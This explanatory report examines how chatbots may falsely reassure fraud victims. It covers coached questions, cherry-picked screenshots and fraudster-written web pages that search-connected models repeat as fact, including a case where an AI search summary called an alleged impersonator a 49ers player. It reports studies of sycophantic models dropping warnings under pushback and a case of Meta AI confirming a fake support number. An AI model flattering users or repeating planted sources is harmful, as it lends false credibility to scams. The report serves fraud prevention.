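Asking for a short answer can have a similar effect. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as money, health and safety. Each scenario had two or three critical items, meaning information that would change the decision or protect the user. When memory held neutral notes about the user, 4 to 16 percent of answers missed at least one item. Adding a single saved preference for short, simple answers raised the share from 16 to 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4 to 12 percent for GPT-6 Luna, one of the two least affected models. Of the answers that missed an item, 78 to 96 percent gave no sign that anything was missing.

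An AI wrote the scenarios, one person reviewed them, and two AI judges graded the answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the comparison between answers with and without the preference. Short answers can still be safe. In one case, Gemini kept a warning about where to place a generator in a 23-word reply. Many users have presumably asked for brief answers long before they meet a scammer. If so, a scammer could benefit from a missing warning without coaching anyone.

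### Supplying the fraudster's documents

A victim may paste in a platform's "audit report" and ask the chatbot to summarise how the platform protects customers' money. An accurate summary will repeat the promoter's claims, and the chatbot's neutral prose may make them look as if someone has checked them.

Smaller models often repeat what they have just read. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models, from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families, on passages that contained a planted false answer. Across the 2,350 questions they answered, the models gave the planted answer 59.6 percent of the time, another wrong answer 36.2 percent, and the right answer from their own knowledge only 4.3 percent. When given the correct passage instead, the same models matched the right answer exactly on between 53 and 73 percent of questions.

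The large models behind popular chatbots may resist much better. But in the experiment, a model could at least have learned the true answer in training. If a fake platform appeared only last month, its brochure may be the chatbot's only source of information about it. The chatbot can point out that the returns are implausible or that nobody has confirmed the auditor's name, but it cannot tell from the brochure whether the customers' money exists.

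### How much an approving answer should count

How far approval should raise a victim's confidence depends on how often the chatbot would approve of a genuine scheme and how often it would approve of a fraud. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds after approval = odds before × P(approval if genuine) / P(approval if fraud).

Suppose, for illustration, that when users describe schemes in full, a chatbot approves 80 percent of the genuine ones and 2 percent of the frauds. Someone who is undecided starts with even odds that a scheme is genuine. Approval is 40 times as likely for a genuine scheme as for a fraud, so it raises the odds to 40 to 1, and the person's belief that the scheme is genuine rises from 50 percent to about 98 percent.

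Suppose a coached question leaves out everything that distinguishes the fraud from an honest investment. The chatbot then approves 95 percent of the time whether the investment is honest or fraudulent. The ratio is 95/95, or 1, so approval carries no information, and the victim's belief that the investment is honest should stay at 50 percent. If she doesn't know this and takes the approval as a verdict on the full facts, her belief will rise to 98 percent. The chatbot may have made no mistake, but she misunderstood what it was judging, and all 48 points of the increase come from that misunderstanding.

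Coaching can do damage without hiding everything. If it raised the approval rate for frauds only to 40 percent, with genuine schemes at 95 percent, the ratio between the two rates would fall from 40 to about 2.4, and approval would justify about 70 percent confidence that a scheme is genuine. Even odds are also a generous starting point for an offer from a stranger. If someone thinks such offers have a 5 percent chance of being genuine, approval based on a full description would raise that to only 68 percent.

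Flattery can produce the same error. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models an AI's message as a combination of the truth, random error and a push towards whatever the user already favours. The user allows for the push she expects. If the real push is stronger, she mistakes the excess for evidence and becomes more confident in her own view. A victim whom a scammer has coached to frame her question a certain way makes a similar mistake when she underestimates how selective that framing was.

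### Asking many times and showing one answer

Chatbots usually vary their answers, so a promoter could ask about a scheme in many separate conversations, then post a screenshot of the only favourable reply. If the same illustrative chatbot wrongly approves a fully described fraud 2 percent of the time, the chance that it refuses 50 times in a row is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. The promoter would therefore have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one approval in 50 conversations, without faking the screenshot or leaving any facts out of the question.

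A genuine scheme would almost certainly win at least one approval in 50 tries, so the ratio is about 100/64, or 1.6. The table compares how much an approval should count as evidence to someone who knows how the promoter obtained it.

| How the approval came about (illustrative) | Approval if genuine | Approval if fraud | Belief, starting at 50% | Belief, starting at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full description, asked once | 80% | 2% | 98% | 68% |
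| Coached question, asked once | 95% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Full description, asked 50 times, best reply shown | nearly 100% | 64% | 61% | 8% |

The 64 percent figure depends on every try being independent and having the same 2 percent chance of success. At the other extreme, a chatbot might always approve the same 2 percent of frauds and never approve the rest. Fifty tries with the same fraud would then work no better than one. Real chatbots probably fall between these extremes.

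Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, put 270 real questions about digital security and privacy to five models, ten times each. The commercial models sometimes contradicted themselves, even on questions that they usually answered well. Llama 4's answers were the most consistent but also the worst on average, so consistency is not a sign of accuracy. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), models judged the same moral dilemmas repeatedly. Where a model's verdicts varied more between runs, a change to the text was also more likely to flip its verdict. If judgments about investments behave in the same way, a promoter who keeps asking is much more likely to get a favourable answer about a plausible fraud than about a crude one that every answer condemns.

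Economists have studied people who run several tests and report the ones they like. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one experiment and reports its result, but can then run more experiments in private and disclose only some of the outcomes. If the receiver knows the maximum number of extra experiments, the sender can prove that nothing is hidden by disclosing that many extra results. If the receiver is sufficiently unsure of the number, and the sender would gain from being selective, the receiver's suspicion leaves the sender worse off than a binding promise to run no more experiments would have.

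A promoter can question a chatbot a practically unlimited number of times and share only the best answer, so a wary reader should give his screenshot very little weight. But a church member who sees one screenshot in the group chat may well assume that he has shared every result. Dai and colleagues call what a receiver believes under that assumption "naive belief". She could avoid the promoter's selection by giving a chatbot a full description of the offer herself and counting the first answer.

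### Can selected truths mislead an ideal reasoner?

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether a flattering chatbot could mislead someone who reasons perfectly from what she is told. The paper is about users who become certain of strange beliefs over long conversations, not about fraud.

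A user starts undecided between two hypotheses, one true and one false. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The bot privately draws two facts, each with a 3 in 5 chance of pointing towards the truth. It replies sycophantically with probability π, giving whatever would best support her stated opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise it replies impartially, reporting one of the two facts at random. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming every reply is impartial.

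Under these settings, each fact on the false side multiplies the odds of the false hypothesis by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5. She passes 99 percent confidence in it once she has heard twelve more facts for it than against it. The researchers called this a catastrophic spiral and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial bot. They were significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 half of the simulated users ended up certain of the falsehood. A bot that made up facts at random, without regard to her opinion, did less harm at every value of π above zero, so the feedback between her opinion and the bot's replies added to the harm.

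The version closest to coached framing is a "factual" sycophant, which can choose which of its facts to report but never invents one. When the user states the false opinion, the chance that at least one of the bot's two facts supports it is 1 − (3/5)², or 16 in 25. An impartial bot would report a supporting fact only 10 times in 25. The user hears only true statements, but she assumes the bot picked them at random. Spirals became less common with the factual sycophant but still increased with π.

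The researchers also modelled an informed user, who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and estimates how much during the conversation. This user did far better than an uninformed one, but spirals still exceeded the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. They declined at higher levels because the flattery became easy to detect. The factual bot was more effective against the informed user than the inventive bot was, probably because selected truths show fewer signs of sycophancy.

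The phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the title needs some qualification. The large effects occur for the uninformed user, who reasons correctly from a false assumption about the bot. The informed user has the right model, so averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, she can reach 99 percent confidence in the falsehood in only about 1 percent of conversations. Chandra and colleagues reasonably reply that even a small increase would affect many people when a chatbot has a billion users.

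Much of this applies to fraud, particularly the finding that true statements can mislead a careful person who doesn't know how they were selected. In a coached question, though, the selection can happen before the chatbot is involved. The fraudster chooses which facts go in, so even a perfectly impartial chatbot, with π at zero, may return a false reassurance. Reducing sycophancy, which the researchers recommend, would not prevent that.

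Fraud is worse than the simulation in some respects. The simulated bot only validates the user's opinion, whether true or false, whereas a fraudster always pushes the same way. The victim also does not start undecided. If weeks of messages have already made her 90 percent sure, she needs only six more supporting facts than opposing ones to pass 99 percent, while an undecided person would need twelve more.

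In other respects the simulation is too pessimistic. Its bot has only two weak facts per round, while a real chatbot may recognise a common scam and give a warning that is much stronger evidence than any of those facts. Victims also get strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a failed withdrawal. The simulation models a feedback loop of a hundred rounds, so the simpler calculation with approval rates is a better guide for someone who asks a chatbot a single question about a platform.

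Some evidence also comes from real people. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, first showed mathematically that if a chatbot draws its examples from a user's own guess, and she treats them as independent evidence, she tends to become more confident but, on average, no closer to the truth. They then asked 557 people to work out a rule about sets of three numbers with a chatbot's help. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers must be even. If a participant guessed that the numbers went up by two, a chatbot told to confirm guesses might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the true rule and the wrong guess.

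Of the people who received confirming examples, 8.4 percent found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent of those who saw random sets of even numbers. Among those who used GPT-5.1 with no special instructions, 5.9 percent found it, and their confidence rose about as much as that of people using a deliberately agreeable chatbot. More people dropped out of the random condition, which may have affected the comparison, and a five-minute puzzle doesn't involve the hope or money of a real investment. Still, a victim's question can easily draw a confirming example like 8-10-12. A correct answer about a firm's registration or the tax on crypto gains is equally consistent with an honest platform and a fake one.

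## What experiments and real cases show about chatbots' answers to scam victims

Chatbots usually warn people who describe a fraudulent investment in full, even those who are plainly excited about it. The best evidence for this is an experiment that Powdthavee ran in spring 2026 with seven AI models and 1,201 people. The experiment is weaker evidence about coached victims, because every description of a fraud included the facts that showed it was a fraud.

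### Twelve investments and two kinds of investor

Powdthavee wrote descriptions of twelve investments. Three were sound, including an S&P 500 index fund and a US government bond fund. Three were risky but legitimate, such as an unregulated peer-to-peer lender in Southeast Asia. The other six were schemes that no adviser should endorse, in three bands:

1. Impossible returns. A private fund claimed 40 percent every year with almost no volatility, and a cryptocurrency trading bot claimed 15 percent a month, which compounds to about 435 percent a year.
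2. A structure that regulators already associate with fraud. One company sold plots of land on the promise of planning permission that nobody had applied for. An offshore platform offered binary options, which are bets on whether a price will rise or fall within minutes.
3. Implausible results with no single decisive detail. One fund, modelled on Bernard Madoff's, reported 12 percent a year for nine years without a loss, and a currency trading firm averaged 18 percent.

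The third band was meant to require inference, but the Madoff-style description gives the scheme a nine-year record that covers both the 2008 financial crisis and the market disruption of 2020, which is impossible. A model could have detected this contradiction, so the scheme may have been easier to recognize as fraud than Powdthavee intended.

Each conversation opened with either a neutral investor asking for an honest assessment or an enthusiastic one calling the opportunity exciting and admitting to being "already fairly keen". Both then gave the same description of the investment and ended by asking whether it was legitimate, what the main risks or red flags were, and whether the model would recommend it. Running each combination of model, investment and opening 20 times produced 3,360 conversations.

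In the second message, the investor pushed back in one of five ways, for example by claiming to have done research or mentioning a friend who was happy with the returns. In the third, the investor asked the model to justify its warning or reconsider it. The whole conversation was in each model's input, so a model that withdrew its warning was contradicting its own earlier answer.

GPT-4o scored the warnings in the answers on a scale where 0 meant no warning, 3 a clear warning that identified risks, and 5 an unambiguous statement that the scheme was a fraud or scam. It also recorded whether a typical retail investor would read each answer as endorsing the investment, which is close to the test for a false reassurance.

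### Enthusiasm mattered less than the choice of model

The first warnings about the six bad schemes were negligibly stronger for enthusiastic investors (4.64 on average) than for neutral ones (4.57), although Powdthavee had predicted that enthusiasm would weaken them. Every model gave strong warnings on average, from 4.37 for GPT-4o mini to 4.87 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o scored none of the first answers as endorsing any of the six schemes.

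Pushing back had more effect, at least on some models. After one round of pushback, GPT-4o mini's warnings fell by an average of 2.33 points, to roughly the level of moderate caution. Llama 3.3's fell by 0.79 and GPT-4o's by 0.52, while Claude's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's became slightly firmer. Neither the investor's opening message nor the kind of pressure in the second message made a meaningful difference to these changes.

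Across 3,350 observations, a model moved from not endorsing a scheme to endorsing it only nine times. But this count leaves out some worrying answers. In one conversation about the Madoff-style fund, GPT-4o mini dropped its warning and supplied a checklist for going ahead after the investor claimed to have done more research. A victim could easily conclude that the research had answered the chatbot's objections.

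The wording of the third message mattered more. Models gave firmer warnings when the investor asked for a specific reason not to go ahead, and weaker ones when the investor asked what it would take to win their support. This part of the analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people can get a franker answer by asking for the case against the investment.

Gemini's warnings about the risky but legitimate products averaged 1.93, compared with 3.60 for Claude, and it also did worse than the other models on the third band of bad schemes. Powdthavee suggests that Gemini is better at recognising familiar patterns of fraud than at reasoning about plausible ones. If so, coaching could weaken its warnings more than other models', since a fraud without its most obvious features looks much like an ordinary risky product.

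The main experiment left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's first message. Powdthavee therefore repeated the opening questions with four models and several system prompts, collecting 1,920 answers. A prompt telling the model to be encouraging and to match the user's energy lowered the average warning score by 0.44 points for enthusiastic investors and by 0.24 for neutral ones. All the answers still contained a warning, but a company's instruction to be cheerful may weaken warnings more than a customer's excitement does.

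### Human advisers and the cost of caution

The human participants were American adults whom Powdthavee recruited online. Each read one of the same descriptions and replied as if they were a knowledgeable adviser. They were not financial professionals, but more than three quarters got at least four out of five questions right on a financial literacy test.

| Investment | Models that endorsed it at first | People who endorsed it at first |
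|---|---|---|
| Sound funds | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Risky but legitimate products | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Schemes no adviser should endorse | 0% | 13–14% |

An investor's enthusiasm barely affected the human advisers either. They endorsed 13.3 percent of the bad schemes for neutral investors and 14.1 percent for enthusiastic ones, so most of their errors came from failing to recognise a fraud. After pushback, 16 to 26 percent of the advisers reported that they had stopped giving a warning, depending on the scheme and the opening. The range for the models was 0 to 8 percent. This comparison is less reliable than the one in the table because GPT-4o could not score the second replies of more than a quarter of the advisers, and when it could, it found fewer dropped warnings than they had reported.

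The models also declined to endorse most of the sound funds, so when a model declines to endorse an investment, that is weaker evidence against it than when a human adviser does. People endorsed 78.3 percent of the sound funds and about 13.7 percent of the bad schemes. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts out 50 percent confident that an investment is sound should become about 85 percent confident if a human adviser endorses it, and 20 percent confident if the adviser declines to. An endorsement from one of these models would justify much more confidence than a human adviser's, but if a model merely declines to endorse the investment, confidence should fall only to 36 percent.

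The warnings were more informative than the recommendations. The models gave almost no warnings about the sound funds and strong ones about the frauds, so an investor who read the whole answer could tell them apart. Powdthavee worries that investors who see too many warnings about legitimate risks will start to ignore them. Scam filters can also give too many warnings. In a test for *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), Gemini classified 351 harmless messages as scams, while a small model trained for the task made four errors in 1,426 messages.

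The zero in the table depends partly on what counts as an endorsement. GPT-4o did not count answers as endorsements if they advised the investor to check with a regulator or a professional first. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), a study of manipulated web pages, uses a stricter rule and counts a recommendation as an endorsement even if it comes with generic advice to consult someone. A hopeful investor might well read "promising, but talk to an adviser first" as approval.

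Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored 250 of the answers and agreed with GPT-4o every time about whether there was a warning, but it found 50 endorsements where GPT-4o had found eight. Powdthavee attributes the disagreement to the high-risk schemes, although the percentages match only the whole sample, which also included sound funds and risky products. The evidence that models warn about openly described frauds is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they never endorse them.

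### The facts stayed in the question

The description of the cryptocurrency bot given to the models said that its operators were anonymous, that no major regulator had registered it and that investors had to wait 90 days to withdraw. Someone who learned of the bot from an online boyfriend might know none of this. If she did know, a scammer coaching her would have good reason to make her leave it out. He would also be unlikely to suggest asking about red flags, which the investor did in every one of Powdthavee's conversations.

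The experiment is therefore good evidence about enthusiasm and pressure, but it did not test omission. None of the six schemes involved a romance, so the models never had to connect an investment with a stranger's affection. Powdthavee acknowledges that real fraud is rarely so clear-cut.

Research on other financial tasks suggests that chatbots could do worse on the missing test. *The Price of Agreement* (2026) examined AI systems that do financial work for companies. Their accuracy fell by a small to modest amount when a user disputed a correct answer, but much further when the researchers supplied personal information about the user that pointed away from the correct answer. A model may therefore resist a user's argument but still rely too heavily on the background it receives.

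*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI agent assessed sales leads. When the company's own records contradicted a salesperson who had an interest in the outcome, the agent accepted the salesperson's claims in nearly every case. A chatbot advising a fraud victim often has no such records to compare with the scammer's claims.

Researchers could remove one fact at a time from Powdthavee's descriptions, then measure when the warnings disappear and whether the model requests the missing facts before it answers. A limited search of research papers found no published experiment of this kind.

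### Why chatbots flatter people about their personal lives

Chatbots seem much more agreeable when people ask about their own behaviour. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong in a dispute. The community had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases on average. When users described harmful acts, including deception and illegal conduct, the models endorsed 47 percent of them.

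The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with either an agreeable chatbot or one that did not flatter them. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship than the other group. In another experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. It may also have a stronger effect on fraud victims who see a chatbot as independent.

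Both studies tested GPT-4o, so newer models cannot fully explain why Powdthavee found so little flattery. Powdthavee's explanation is that fraud can conflict with arithmetic or a regulator's rules, whereas people can reasonably disagree about who was at fault in a quarrel. Developers also train models to avoid causing harm, and this training may override the tendency to flatter when the signs of fraud are clear. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them. Ambiguity cannot fully explain the difference, because models in Cheng and colleagues' study also endorsed some clearly wrong acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

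The questions also differed. Powdthavee's investor asked the model to assess someone else's product and list its faults, which a model can do without criticising the investor. In the *Science* study, the questions concerned the user's own conduct. The scoring differed too, because Cheng and colleagues excluded answers that neither affirmed the user nor declined to do so.

A victim of romance baiting might ask a chatbot whether a trading platform is sound, or whether she was right to keep her boyfriend's advice from her daughter. The second question is closer to those in the *Science* study, and a sympathetic answer could help the scammer keep her isolated even if it never mentioned an investment. Neither study tested this mixture of romance and money, so it is unclear which result would apply.

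### Tests that show models the scam itself

Most other research on fraud gives the model a scammer's message rather than a victim's question about it. *Fraud-R1* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses 8,564 such messages, built from 146 real cases in English and Chinese. A language model wrote them, starting with a basic version of each fraud and then adding false credentials, urgency and emotional appeals. If a tested model asked for more details, it received the next, more persuasive version. It failed if it was still asking after four rounds.

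The researchers tested 15 models in two roles. As a general assistant, GPT-4o resisted 97.5 percent of fraudulent services, a category that includes fake investment platforms, and 97 percent of frauds based on an online relationship. When it played the person receiving the message, those figures fell to 77 and 72 percent. For fake job offers, its rate fell from 77 percent to about 1 percent. Overall success rates across both roles ranged from 39 percent for GLM-3-turbo to 93 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and most models did worse in Chinese than in English.

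Victims normally use a chatbot as an adviser, so the assistant results are more relevant, and they are encouraging for investment and romance frauds. They also suggest that victims should paste in the scammer's actual messages, because their own summaries may leave out signs a model would recognise. However, Yang and colleagues removed every case they considered ambiguous, so their benchmark has much the same limitation as Powdthavee's scenarios.

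*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) includes ambiguous cases among its 2,742 real examples, which are mostly messages and screenshots. It labels each one as a scam, clean or uncertain. "Uncertain" means that even an expert could not decide without outside information such as the sender's address. Of the 1,270 examples that came from Reddit users asking whether something was a scam, 436, or about a third, were uncertain.

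The best of the nine models put 64 to 65 percent of the examples in the right category, compared with 47 percent for always answering "scam." The models were old and had to choose one of three labels, whereas a chatbot could have asked a question, so the score is weak evidence about the advice people get today. The uncertain examples are more instructive because they came from people who wanted help and were presumably not hiding anything, yet their posts often did not show whether they were dealing with a scam.

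Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, had one model play a scammer and another play the target in 18,648 conversations. The scam succeeded in only 4.1 to 5.4 percent of them, depending on the language. The conversations lasted at most ten turns, whereas a romance-baiting scammer may spend months on one victim. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT models because they refused to produce the scammer's lines. They caution against treating the success rate as an estimate for real scams.

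All seven of Powdthavee's models are older than those in general use in December 2026. A limited search found no published test of late-2026 models on questions from fraud victims, though developers may have run unpublished ones. *FraudBench* (2026) is more recent than Powdthavee's experiment but tests AI agents that work for banks. The newest model found in any of the scam tests was GPT-5.2, in *Semi-Automated Detection of Gaps in LLM Security Knowledge* (2026). It identified impostor scams more precisely once researchers gave it definitions from consumer-protection organisations, which suggests that it had lacked some information about these scams.

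Newer models probably flatter people less. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* mentions recent benchmarks in which sycophancy had weakened. Less flattery alone would not help a victim whose question leaves out the decisive facts.

### Victims whom a chatbot warned

Sierra and Koury (2025) describe a typical romance-baiting fraud in *Pig butchering*. Margaret Loke, a widow in her 70s from San Jose, California, met a man called Ed on Facebook through a friend. Ed wrote every morning, would not meet her and insisted that they keep the romance secret. Her first $15,000 seemed to earn a large profit within seconds. She then sent $672,000 from her retirement account in three payments, and another $300,000 from a second mortgage.

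The app showed a balance of $2.4 million when she tried to cash out. Ed told her the account was frozen and she needed a million dollars to release it. She then asked ChatGPT, which told her it was a scam and that she should go to the police. The answer was right, but she had already lost nearly $1 million. It may still have kept her from borrowing more, which Ed was urging her to do.

Other victims also asked a chatbot only after they had sent money. The Vibes' *Woman realises she lost RM150k in online investment scam* (2026) reports that a human resources manager in Malaysia consulted ChatGPT in May 2026, after her withdrawals had repeatedly failed and the investment app had blocked her account. Deccan Herald reported that a 77-year-old man in Bengaluru, India, had paid 6.71 million rupees to a fake wealth adviser before an answer from ChatGPT helped him avoid losing more.

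A woman in Nanjing, China, asked an AI assistant much sooner. 荔枝新闻's *女子遇诈骗被AI一句话拆穿* (2026), a Chinese news item from June, reports that someone she had met online offered her part-time work. She paid 59 yuan, about $8, and completed a task that was supposed to attract customers to an online shop. She received no wages, and the scammers demanded several thousand yuan more. The assistant told her that it was a scam and that she should go to a police station immediately, which she did. This was a job scam, not an investment fraud, but it shows that a warning can save much more money when the victim has paid very little.

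### A victim whom a chatbot reassured

Dave Gaudreau, a former Manitoba politician, wanted to contact Facebook in 2024 and found a support number online. He suspected it might be fake, so he asked Meta AI, the assistant inside Facebook Messenger, which replied that the number was legitimate. heise's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters* reports that he then called the number and reached scammers, who had him install an app. He later said he had no reason to doubt an answer from Meta's own product. Police in Winnipeg opened an investigation, according to the University of Manitoba's *Winnipeg man caught in scam* (2024).

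Gaudreau followed fraud-prevention advice by checking before he called. His question was short, neutral and complete, so he did not flatter or coach the chatbot into its answer. The software developer Willison (2024) called the answer a total hallucination, meaning the model had made up the confirmation. If Willison is right, Meta AI falsely reassured Gaudreau, but it was not an unwitting validator, because the scammers had not influenced its answer.

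A brief web search in English and Chinese found only this case of a chatbot reassuring a victim, though others may well exist. The case did not involve an investment.

### Why the reported cases favour warnings

News reports cannot show how often chatbots give victims good advice. A victim who is warned by a chatbot learns of the fraud from it, so she mentions it when she tells the police or a reporter what happened. If the chatbot falsely reassures her instead, she keeps paying, and when she discovers the fraud months later, she may have forgotten the conversation, be embarrassed by it or not connect it with her loss. Reporters also have an easy headline when an AI exposes a scam.

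Suppose chatbots warned half of the victims who asked and reassured the other half. If reporters heard about one in 50 of the warnings and one in 500 of the reassurances, the news would contain ten warnings for every reassurance. These rates are invented, but the true ones could easily be as lopsided. A bias in the other direction hides some warnings, because most people who ask early, receive a warning and never pay have nothing to report.

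The timing of the questions also makes the successes look easier. By the time Loke asked ChatGPT, Ed had demanded a million dollars to unfreeze her account. Sierra and Koury do not report what she typed, but if she mentioned the demand, she gave the model the decisive evidence. If she had asked before her first $15,000 payment, when Ed seemed to be just a kind man who knew about crypto, the model would have had far fewer signs of a scam to recognise.

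## When fraudsters shape the web pages that a chatbot reads

A chatbot that can search the web can look up a platform or an adviser and find facts that a victim left out of her question, so search should make scam coaching less effective. But search also gives a fraudster another way to influence the answer, because he can write some of the pages that the chatbot finds.

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means publishing or arranging web content so that chatbots repeat it. Honest businesses have good reason to do this, since one in four affluent Americans begin their search for a financial adviser on ChatGPT or Gemini instead of Google, according to a 2025 survey by the company Wealthtender that Cohen cites. Michael Barrasso, whose startup sells a GEO tool to advisers, told Cohen that a firm should give the same name, address and phone number everywhere it appears online. He also recommends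 client reviews, a Google business profile and a website that gives the adviser's registration number in machine-readable form. A fraudster can follow nearly all of this advice and can copy a real adviser's registration number.

### How a few pages become one confident answer

Suppose a woman asks a search-connected chatbot about a man she met online, who says he manages a cryptocurrency fund. Products differ in the details, but most go through four steps:

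1. The model turns her question into one or more search queries, such as the man's name and the word "fund".
2. A search engine returns matching pages, ranked by signals such as relevance and popularity. These signals do not measure truth directly. If hardly anyone else has written about the man, his own pages will come first.
3. The system copies passages from some of the pages into the model's input, next to her question. They might come from a LinkedIn profile, a press release and the description of a podcast, with little to show that he wrote all three.
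4. The model writes an answer that fits the passages. Three pages on which he calls himself a fund manager can become one sentence stating that he is a fund manager.

Jason Friedman, who runs the adviser directory AdvisorFinder, told Cohen that older search engines gave people ten links to judge for themselves, while AI search blends everything into a single answer. Barrasso called AI search "a corroboration engine, not a verification engine", meaning it looks for agreement among sources without checking whether they are right. Both men run businesses that measure or improve advisers' visibility to chatbots, and neither offered experimental evidence, but their description fits the way these systems work.

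Agreement is good evidence only when the sources are independent. Suppose a page calling the man a fund manager is three times as likely to exist if he is one as if he is not. Three pages by unconnected authors would multiply the odds that he is one by 27 (3 × 3 × 3), raising a reader's confidence from 5 percent to about 59 percent. If he wrote all three himself, the second and third add almost nothing, since a man willing to post the claim once could easily post it again. The odds then rise only about threefold, and the reader's confidence should reach about 14 percent. A chatbot that counts his pages as three independent sources therefore overestimates the likelihood that he is a fund manager.

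A fraudster who has put such pages in place can tell a victim to "look me up". He doesn't need to coach her on how to frame the question, because she can ask a neutral one in her own words, leave nothing out and still get his account of himself. The invitation may even reassure her, since a man with something to hide would seem unlikely to suggest a search. He also chooses the name she will search for, and an unusual name or a newly invented platform works well for him because few other pages will compete with his.

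### The man who said he played for the 49ers

Federal prosecutors in Oregon accuse Daejon Love, 35, of defrauding women by posing as a player for the San Francisco 49ers, an American football team, or as a rich property investor (U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Oregon, *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged*, 2026). They allege that Love met most of the women through dating apps, convinced many of them that the relationship was sincere, and offered them investments that did not exist, while Taylor Chan, 18, posed as his financial adviser. Prosecutors say the pair received about $1.3 million from 26 identified women between February 2022 and August 2026, when officers arrested both men at Boise airport.

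A grand jury later indicted Love for conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He pleaded not guilty on October 13, and his trial is due to start on December 15, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Fake 49er Indicted In Fraud Case* (2026). The FBI said in September that 35 more women had come forward, which would bring the number of alleged victims to more than 60, Ruskin reported in *FBI Alleges 35 Additional Victims in Fraud Case Against Fake 49ers Player* (2026). Investigators were still confirming that the same two men had targeted these women, Baller Alert reported in *Fake 49ers Player Case*.

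Much of the alleged fraud relied on staged confirmation. Chan sent messages to Love urging him to invest, and Love forwarded screenshots to the women. The two men also showed women fake gains on three-way video calls. Love sometimes told women who had no cash to take out personal loans, and he blocked those who ran out of money or asked too many questions.

He also posed as a football player online. According to REVOLT, an FBI affidavit describes how he recorded real players' videos from his screen, sometimes removed identifying details, and presented the footage as his own. He spent more than $1,160 at a custom football helmet maker and filmed himself signing what looked like a contract with the team. He also bought services from two companies that sell followers, likes and views, according to Cohen. One TikTok video about which teammates he texted most tagged the 49ers and had nearly 100,000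 views. *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026) reports that representatives of the league and the team told investigators that neither had ever employed him.

In the affidavit, FBI special agent Tyler Esswein wrote that because of these posts, search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player". Investigators entered Love's first and last name in search engines in January 2026, and the results sometimes depicted him as a player.

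The complaint also includes a screenshot of a Google search for "daejon love 49ers". The results include links to his own social media and a link to the team's official roster, which could have exposed him. Someone looking through the links might have opened the roster, but someone who read only a summary would have depended on whether the model had used it. The search terms may also have helped him, because a query that joins his name to the team will favour pages that make the same connection, and he had written most of those.

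News outlets disagree about how deliberate this was. WSB-TV's *Man posing as NFL player may have dozens more catfishing victims* (2026) reports that the suspects used AI to manipulate Google's results so that women would not find anything suspicious. Baller Alert also attributes to the FBI the claim that Love manipulated the results. But the affidavit passage that Cohen quotes describes the false results as a consequence of Love's posts and does not say that he was targeting search engines. A sworn statement deserves more weight than a news summary. Love's posts would have impressed women who saw them directly, so he had a reason to publish them even if he never thought about chatbots.

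Whatever he intended at first, he noticed the result. Defector's *daejon love will go down as a scammer for the ages* describes a video in which he answers questions about how he reached the league. It opens with two screenshots of a Google AI answer that calls him a 49ers receiver. "That's Google, that's not me, that's Google," he says. According to REVOLT, the Los Angeles Times reviewed a similar Instagram story in which he then pointed to an injured finger to explain why he was not playing.

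The answer on his screen was an AI Overview, a summary that a Google model writes above the search results. It works much like a search-connected chatbot answering a single question. If the screenshots were genuine, which the affidavit makes plausible, the case meets the first two conditions for an unwitting validator, because the assistant was real and Love had supplied its sources. The third condition is that viewers treat the answer as independent of him, and his comment on the video argued that they should.

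### Did any victim rely on the answer?

The fourth condition is that the answer raised a victim's confidence, and nobody has shown publicly that it did. Prada (2026), in *The Fake NFL Star Who Allegedly Used Google's AI*, writes as though women searched for Love and saw the AI Overview, but does not identify any who did. Cohen does not name any either, and the prosecutors' announcement does not mention AI or search results.

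The dates also limit how many women could have relied on the AI answer. The alleged fraud began in February 2022, and Google did not release AI Overviews to the American public until May 2024. Women who paid in the first two years must have had other reasons to believe him. Those who paid later had the same reasons, including the video calls and the fake balances, so even a woman who remembers seeing the AI answer might not know how much it influenced her.

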